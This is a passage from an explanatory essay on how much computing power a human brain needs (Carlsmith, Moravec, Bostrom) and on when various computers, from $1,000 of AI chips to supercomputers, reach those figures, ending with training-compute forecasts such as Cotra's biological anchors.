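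10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

or only 11 per cent more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these combining points than there are inputs, so the cost can grow only about elevenfold. This works if the computer updates every input at every step anyway. If it counts only arriving spikes, as Carlsmith does, then hundreds of combining points that need constant updates could multiply the cost by 100 or more.

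The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial neural networks to imitate a single neuron from the cortex. They fed random signals to a detailed computer model of such a neuron and looked for a network that could predict the model's output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the currents that depend on NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those currents.

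Carlsmith worked out what the larger network costs to run. Its first layer handles 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps for 128 channels, and the other six layers handle 128 inputs each in the same way:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million
6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

That totals about 9 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. Counting both operations, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is two million times his middle estimate.

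He doesn't give the result much weight. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper limit, since someone might find a smaller one that works as well. A brain may also not need its neurons to be predictable to the millisecond. And a system can be hard to predict without being computationally powerful. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, teaching a living neuron a task that needs a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for high estimates would be much stronger.

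Other evidence suggests that imitating every neuron is more detail than necessary. When researchers record from thousands of neighbouring neurons, the combined activity varies in only about ten independent ways, as if the neurons jointly represented ten quantities. Carlsmith says he would investigate this possibility first if he had more time, because it could greatly reduce the estimate of the processing power required.

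### What brain simulations add

Estimates of the processing power needed to simulate a human brain depend on the simulation's level of detail. A group at IBM estimated in 2009 that a real-time simulation would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a figure of 10¹⁸ in 2012 for a very detailed simulation, and 4 × 10²⁹ in 2018 for a simulation of the brain's molecules. None of these estimates shows how much of that detail a brain needs in order to think.

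A simulation that behaved like the animal would show that its level of detail was sufficient. The obvious animal to start with is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Even with the membrane currents of every neuron included, the worm would need only

302 × 1.2 million ≈ 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

which is far less than a single V100 provides. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who worked on the project OpenWorm, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. The obstacle was mostly missing knowledge, such as how strongly each connection acts, and a faster computer doesn't supply that.

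More data may not be enough either. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose every part they could observe and change. The methods turned up interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. If they can't explain a chip that engineers fully understand, they are unlikely to have already identified the right level of detail for the brain.

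### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the neurons. If a computer can already do the job of some part of the brain, its speed is enough for that part.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres carry its output to the brain. Each signals changes in brightness in one small patch of the image, in effect detecting an edge or a movement. The retina handles about ten images a second. Moravec, who built robots, knew that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

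10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. He assumed the brain was about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This is 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Moravec accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time.

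*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) supports the estimate with a comparison from chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. This is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he has no separate evidence for the fraction, so the comparison shows only that the estimate isn't absurd. Other tasks would give very different answers. Moravec himself estimates that people do general calculations at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second.

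Both steps of the retina estimate are open to question. The size ratio depends on whose measurements one uses. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but Sarpeshkar's figures give it a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 4,000 times that volume. Scaling by neuron count gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapse count gives 100,000 to a million. Moravec's 10⁹ could therefore become anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

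Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to enormous differences in brightness. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that a retina sends to the brain, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and it scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher requirement, because reproducing exact patterns of spikes is harder than doing something equally useful with an image, and nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

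Another open question is whether the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Bostrom argued that evolution has probably optimised the retina's simple task more thoroughly than higher thought, in which case the cortex would need less computing per neuron than the retina does. On the other hand, the cortex learns more and has denser connections, with many feedback loops.

Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, using an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2. It takes about 10⁹ FLOPs to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then needed to know how much of the brain does this job and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully. For his middle case he assumed between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain and a network 100 times as expensive:

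10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵
10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶

With other assumptions, he got results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He admits that he made up the inputs, and he doubts that the comparison has a right answer. The question "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", a variant of a colleague's analogy, illustrates the problem.

### The limit set by the brain's energy

Physics offers a ceiling that doesn't require anyone to know what neurons do. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possibilities become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a physical system could be in, by k × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.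 The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature T, that requires heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

A brain is at about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C, so

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses at most about 20 watts, and a watt is one joule per second. Dividing the power by the cost of one erasure gives

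20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

The actual limit is a little lower because, by rough estimates, about 40 per cent of the brain's energy is used for upkeep, such as making proteins.

An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it calculates. If it combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result and keeps neither original, it erases at least eight bits. A computer with the brain's temperature and power supply could therefore perform at most 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. The most efficient current multiplier circuit that Carlsmith cites would erase 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

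This would settle the upper limit if brains computed the way ordinary computers do, but they may not. In principle, a machine can carry out any computation while erasing hardly any bits, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Landauer's limit wouldn't restrict such a machine in the same way. To return to the bridge, suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If they built it of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but if they built it of steel, we can infer little from the amount of mortar.

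Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that the brain needs fewer FLOP/s than Landauer's limit suggests, probably by several orders of magnitude. Engineers have found it extremely hard to build machines that compute almost without releasing heat, and neurons show no sign of being that efficient. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, but signals to the next cell only that the neuron fired.

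The limit also implies that the brain can't be doing the same arithmetic as the network that imitates a single neuron, at least not in the way an ordinary computer would. Scaled up to a whole brain, the network would perform 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even 8-bit arithmetic at that rate would erase at least 1.6 × 10²² bits a second, more than twice what the brain's energy allows. But a computer might still need all those operations to imitate what a neuron's physics does with little energy.

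### Communication between neurons

Computers often spend more time fetching data than calculating with it. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a computer can move data around. An edge is a link between two points in a network, and a computer traverses it by following the link from one point to the other. A computer with a high FLOP/s rating can have a low TEPS score if it moves data slowly.

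The research group AI Impacts applied the measure to the brain by counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. Multiplying its estimates of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio it found in a small number of computers, about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its TEPS range would correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

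Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted the estimates. It uses the same count of spikes at synapses as his main method, so the two results aren't independent. The ratio from the computers implies nearly 600 FLOPs for each spike, while his main method assumes 1 to 100. That ratio describes how engineers balanced communication and arithmetic in a few machines, and there is no obvious reason why a brain should share it. Communication might well be a brain's main task, with arithmetic only a small part.

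### How Carlsmith weighs the methods

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting signals, and considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for the processing power needed. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent, partly because of the energy limit and partly because the other methods mostly give lower numbers. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

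In his shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), Carlsmith finds the reasons for thinking that less computing power than his range suggests would be enough, such as redundancy among neurons and the constraints on evolution, more convincing than the reasons for thinking that more is necessary. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it inside a skull and run it on very little energy, while computer designers face none of these restrictions in the same form. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would be.

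There are reasons to discount this lean towards low figures. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, relied on experts willing to discuss the subject with him, and he suspects that such people are more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general. Several also told him that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, rest partly on gut feeling or the tradition a researcher trained in.

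A computer that reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has passed Carlsmith's middle estimate and has ten times the processing power Moravec thought necessary, but only a hundredth of what Bostrom calculated.

### Memory, bandwidth and energy

All these figures are for a computer with enough memory and fast enough access to it, so a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that lacked either could still fall short. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes by allowing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. His estimate of its speed was 100 million MIPS, which gives one megabyte per MIPS, and he noticed that computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history.

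Bostrom concluded that speed would be a greater obstacle than memory, because each synapse stores perhaps one byte but passes on a hundred signals a second. That conclusion doesn't hold at the lower firing rates. If a synapse stores one byte and receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, a computer that uses one FLOP per spike needs at least one byte of memory for each operation it performs per second. Memory has been a problem in practice too. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses of his brain simulation, so his program regenerated them at every time step.

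Bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, may be even harder to provide. If each spike requires the computer to fetch one byte, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second would need a bandwidth of 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. The brain largely avoids this traffic because each synapse both stores and applies its own strength.

The brain also uses very little power, about 20 watts. A V100 draws about 300 watts for its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and use 3,000 watts, as much as 150 brains.

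## Dating the point at which computers match the brain

Anyone who accepts a figure for the brain's processing power can calculate when computers will match it. They have to choose a computer, look up its speed and estimate how long that kind of computer takes to double in speed. The formula is the one for exponential growth, rearranged:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)

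A negative answer means that the computer is already fast enough.

### Bostrom's supercomputer dates

Bostrom did this calculation for the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He compared it with Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, and with his own, 10¹⁷. Moravec's figure gives

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67
log₂ 67 ≈ 6.1 doublings

That takes 6.1 years if speed doubles every 12 months and 9.1 years if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom's own figure is a thousand times higher, which adds ten doublings.

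| Speed needed | Doublings from December 1997 | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom's dates are up to two years later than those the formula gives. He doesn't show his calculation, but rounding the starting speed down to 10¹² would explain much of the difference.

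Both of Bostrom's ranges turned out to be right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as he noted in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. He may have been a little lucky with the second range, because his dates for 10¹⁷ rely on Moore's law until at least 2015. He thought the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so he wouldn't use it to argue for anything after 2012.

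Progress did slow down. The speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 13 months from December 1997 to October 2005, then about every 19 months until June 2026, when LineShine took first place. LineShine kept its lead in November with the same score, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 of the 500 machines on that list were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history.

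The uncertainty about the brain itself has a limited effect on the date. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At 18 months each, these take

1.5 × 13.3 ≈ 20 years

Counting from Bostrom's 1997 machine, parity then falls between the start of 2002 and the end of 2021. That whole range is in the past, so all the estimates imply that supercomputers have already matched the brain, and the estimates differ only on the date. The difference matters more for computers that improve more slowly, because with a doubling time of 2.5 years, the same estimates give dates spread over 33 years.

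### Which computer to compare

Bostrom's dates were for the world's best supercomputers, and he thought general AI researchers might need up to ten more years to get access to machines that fast. Moravec treated the supercomputer date as almost irrelevant. In 1998 he expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000.

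In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom also argued for holding the price constant, but he suggested $100 million. He reasoned that designers were getting more speed by running many processors at once, so the speed of a single processor no longer showed how much computing power people could buy.

The right choice of hardware depends on why someone wants the date, and different choices can give dates decades apart. The largest computer matters for when someone could first run a program as demanding as a brain. A cheap computer matters for when such programs could compete with workers, and the total of all the world's chips matters for how much machine thinking there could be.

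### Peak speed, sustained speed and precision

A computer's speed also depends on which figure is used. LineShine's theoretical peak is higher than its score on the standard test, which consists of solving a huge set of linear equations. If speeds double every 18 months, choosing one figure over the other shifts the date at which computers match the brain by about six months.

Using another test, HPCG, makes a much bigger difference. HPCG imitates programs that spend much of their time moving data around. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports the machine's HPCG score as 22 petaflop/s, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is below Bostrom's 10¹⁷ and a hundredth of the machine's standard score, a difference equal to ten years of progress. LineShine still ranked first in the world on this test too. Nobody knows which test better resembles imitating a brain, but a program that had to fetch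 the strength of a synapse for every spike would also move a lot of data.

Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TOP500's standard test requires 64-bit arithmetic. On a test that allows lower precision for part of the work, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the American machine that ranks second on the standard test, reaches 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its standard score.

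Low precision seems fair for comparisons with the brain. Physics simulations may need all sixteen digits, but Moravec allowed only eight bits for the state of a synapse, and Bostrom allowed five for a signal. AI companies already do much of their work with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

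Peak speed is the manufacturer's specified maximum, and chips run slower when they wait for data or for one another. But peak figures can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while capacity measured by 8-bit peak speed grew only 2.6-fold.

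### The crossing dates

The lowest of the current figures is for $1,000 worth of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on such chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. For 8-bit operations and $1,000, that comes to

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 8 × 1,000 ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

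This is slightly generous, because some of the newest chips owe their best figures to 4-bit arithmetic.

Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years. To reach 10¹⁵, it has to grow 5.7-fold, so

1.7 × log₂ 5.7 ≈ 4.3 years

which leads to the spring of 2030. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes 15.6 years, until the middle of 2041. But the trend from one generation of chips to the next since the early 2010s has been slower, with a doubling about every 2.5 years. At that rate the dates become 2032 and 2048.

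At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10²² operations a second.

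| Computer | Speed (operations a second) | Reached 10¹⁴ | Reached 10¹⁵ | Reached 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, 64-bit, standard test | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (November 2026) | 2005 | 2008 | 2018 |
| The same machine on HPCG | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ (June 2026) | yes | yes | not yet |
| One Nvidia AI chip, peak | 2 × 10¹⁵ (H100, 2022) | 2017 | 2022 | about 2031 |
| $1,000 of AI chips, 8-bit peak | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ (end of 2025) | early 2025 | 2030 to 2032 | 2041 to 2048 |
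| OpenAI's chips, 8-bit peak | 3.5 × 10²¹ (December 2025) | before 2024 | before 2024 | before 2024 |
| All the world's AI chips, 8-bit peak | 3 × 10²² (early 2026) | before 2024 | before 2024 | before 2024 |

The date for a single chip assumes that chips keep getting 1.6 times faster every year, as they have since 2015.

By most of these measures, computers have already matched the brain. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is right, a single chip has been fast enough since 2022, at a price of about $34,000. Even Bostrom's 10¹⁷ takes only fifty H100s, which would have cost $1.3 million in 2025. Computers that reach 10¹⁵ or more still cost more than a personal computer.

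Some higher estimates still exceed what supercomputers can do. In 2005 Bostrom reported that simulating a whole brain in as much detail as the Blue Brain project planned would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. LineShine runs at a ninth of that speed. At the average rate of progress since 2005, supercomputers would close that gap in about five years.

AI data centres are much larger than the top machines on the TOP500 list. Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, or 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at peak. That is about 190 times LineShine's score on the lower-precision test, although the Prometheus figure is a peak and LineShine's is a measured result. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The TOP500 winner is therefore the wrong machine to use when dating parity by "the fastest computer in the world", at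 least for AI.

Fleets this large are better compared with many brains than with one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips had the processing power of 35 million brains if Moravec's estimate is right, 3.5 million if Carlsmith's is, and 35,000 if Bostrom's is. These figures compare only speed, so they don't mean that OpenAI had that many artificial people.

### Moravec's forecast of cheap parity

Moravec predicted that cheap machines with the brain's processing power would be available in the 2020s. His chart of the computing power that $1,000 buys curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which meant that the doubling time was getting shorter. By his figures, speed for a given price grew a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

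Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, and his target was 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. These would take until 2017 at 12 months each, until 2027 at 18 months, and until 2037 at 24 months. His forecast therefore required the doubling time to stay well under two years for a quarter of a century. At the time, scientific magazines and newspapers were publishing warnings that progress in electronics might end within a decade. He pointed out that experienced engineers had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up.

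By Epoch AI's figures, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in the first quarter of 2025, so Moravec was right. However, $1,000 covers only a twenty-sixth of the price of an H100, and that price leaves out the server around the chip. An 8-bit multiplication may also do less than one of Moravec's instructions. But his forecast has room for error. If the rest of the machine doubles the price, parity comes 1.7 years later, in late 2026. If the comparison also requires 16-bit arithmetic, parity comes in 2028, which is still within the decade.

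The forecast did much worse on memory. A $1,000 machine meets Moravec's standard for the brain's speed but not for its memory, which he put at 100 million megabytes. He expected memory to keep pace with speed, at one megabyte per MIPS. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, roughly 25,000 times less than that ratio requires. Holding 100 million megabytes in the chips' own memory would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost $32.5 million. Slower memory is far cheaper, but a program that used it might spend most of its time waiting for data.

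Moravec was also wrong about who would pay for AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, even though the average $1,000 of chips had reached his threshold only the year before. He pictured an expensive machine doing one person's job, but a company can share its machines among about a billion users. His article did give part of the explanation, noting that a large computer could train a program once and that the makers could then copy the result into any number of smaller machines.

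Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed over thirty years:

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | not restated | a supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | about twenty years later |
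| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's processing power rose a hundredfold, first because he began studying the retina instead of counting switching operations, and then because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The machine he expected to match the brain changed from a national project to a personal computer, mostly because the money for a large project never came. Between the mid-1980s and the 1990s, the operations per dollar he required rose a hundredfold, but the date hardly moved because prices had been falling faster than he had assumed.

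This history makes his success less impressive than it looks. The 1974 forecast was for the mid-1980s, and nobody came close to building such a machine. But the target set in the mid-1980s turned out to be too easy. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,700 and delivered about a seventeenth of the H100's performance per dollar, so $10,000 worth of them already provided around 3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

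### Kurzweil's billionfold threshold

Kurzweil's 2045 also comes from a hardware calculation, but with a threshold far above one brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from his 2005 book. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations a second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's spending would buy

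10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations a second

He also put the combined processing power of all living human brains at 10²⁶, equal to ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. In the early 2030s, then, people would be adding that much processing power every year.

Kurzweil didn't count this as the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He moved on to the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second. The same trillion dollars would then buy

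10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ operations a second

which is a billion times the figure for all living brains. That was the level at which he expected a profound and disruptive change in human capability, and so he set the date at 2045. The popular version of the argument, in which a $1,000 computer matches all human brains around 2045, describes the same point on the curve but leaves out the billion.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never explains why the number should be a billion. It might work as an upper limit, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but it is unclear why adding the processing power of the whole human race every year wouldn't be disruptive too. The unexplained choice is a serious problem for the date. By Kurzweil's own forecasts, a billionfold increase takes about 13 years, so each factor of a thousand takes a little over four. If he had set the threshold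 at a thousand times all living brains, the date would have been about 2036, and at a million times, about 2041. The choice also affects the date far more than the estimate of the brain's processing power does, because a billion is 30 doublings and Carlsmith's entire plausible range for the brain is only 13.

AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares the brains alive at one time with the computers made in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. It thinks annual production and the total in use are probably similar, and recent data support this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power in use at the end of the year was new. Counting the whole stock would bring Kurzweil's date forward by less than the time computing power takes to double. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil expects software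 to progress quickly but never estimates how many years this will take, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time for the hardware.

A bigger difficulty is the pace Kurzweil assumed for hardware, 30 doublings in 13 years, or about one every five months. Like Moravec, he believed that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but so far it hasn't shrunk nearly enough. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the end of 2031, a fiftieth of what he expected for the early 2030s. The same sum would buy 10¹⁷ in about 2041 and 10²⁶ in the 2090s. Even this may be too optimistic, because some of the past improvement came from lower precision. AI developers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

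Total production is closer to his schedule, because spending has grown so much. The world added roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 2 × 10²² operations a second, and the amount added has been doubling every nine months. It has to grow 5,000-fold to reach 10²⁶ a year, which takes about 12 doublings, or nine years:

0.75 × log₂ 5,000 ≈ 9.2

That would be 2034 or 2035, only a few years later than Kurzweil expected. But unless chips get cheaper faster than they do now, a year's supply would then cost about $16 trillion, up from about $200 billion in 2025. Growth in spending can make up for slow progress in price-performance for a while, but not for another 30 doublings.

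Kurzweil has nevertheless kept his dates. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. But it describes the singularity differently, as the point at which people connect their brains to computers and gain millions of times the processing power they were born with. The billion in the earlier book compares a year's production of computers with the whole human race, while the millions in the later one compare a person's enlarged mind with that person's own brain. The later threshold also requires a connection to the brain, and trends in chip prices can't predict when that will be possible.

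## Checking whether enough hardware gives human ability

In 2008 the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. Very little changed, because nobody had a program that could use this speed to do a person's work. The main objection to treating hardware parity as the singularity is that a computer fast enough to run a mind still needs the software to do it.

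Even with fast enough hardware, the software can take decades. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 was roughly 4,000 times faster than a detailed simulation of the worm with 302 neurons requires, yet by 2020 nobody had built a faithful simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for AI, because a simulation has to reproduce one particular animal, while an AI can use any method that works.

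### What the hardware forecasters replied

Moravec thought the software would follow once researchers could afford the hardware. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes, he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique written as imagined conversations, has an imagined Moravec argue, plausibly, that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computation shouldn't find it very hard to organize that computation properly. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should then already have matched the agility and vision of spiders, and they hadn't.

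Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected brain research to supply the software. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and that working models of the brain followed soon after the data. Software has progressed rapidly, as he expected, but mostly not through brain research. Developers built today's AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without needing a map of the brain.

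Vinge's view fits the record better, because he expected the software to arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters" of a model that had never worked.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, an undated post that compares Moravec's dates with Kurzweil's, describes two ways AI might catch up with people. It might improve gradually as processing power allows. Or the hardware might come first, and machines would catch up suddenly when someone found the missing software, because the power to run it would already be cheap and plentiful. People call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Foresight Institute put the price of a brain's processing power at between $25,000 and $250,000 when it wrote the post. It also guessed that learning new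 concepts would take far more computation than performing a task already learned.

### From running a model to training it

Machine learning makes that difference measurable. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself during training, and a larger version played 29 million. Carlsmith, who gives these examples, points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. The difficulty of creating the software then depends partly on how many operations the training takes, which a forecaster can try to estimate.

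This helps to explain why parity in 2008 had so little effect. Suppose that training a capable modern model takes 10²⁶ operations, which is about the most that Anthropic used for the majority of its 2026 models. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 3,200 years

The supercomputer of 2008 might have been fast enough to run a mind, but it was far too slow to train one. Training would take 32 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, which supercomputers reached in 2018. LineShine would take about 17 months at the speed it reaches on the standard test. Even these figures assume that the trainers already know the methods of 2026.

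### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used training compute as the threshold in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when some project would be able to afford the computation needed to train it. According to Epoch AI's guide to the method, she treated computation as the main bottleneck.

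She started with the speed needed to run a model about as powerful as a brain, for which she drew on Carlsmith's work. She then estimated how many examples the model would have to learn from, and how long it would have to work on each before finding out how well it had done. She called this time the horizon. Multiplying the three gives the training compute:

speed × horizon × number of examples

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and ten trillion rounds of training, a figure Yudkowsky uses for her approach, show how much the horizon matters.

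- With a horizon of one second, 10¹⁵ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁸ operations
- With a horizon of one hour, 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 10¹³ ≈ 4 × 10³¹ operations
- With a horizon of one year, 10¹⁵ × (3 × 10⁷) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³⁵ operations

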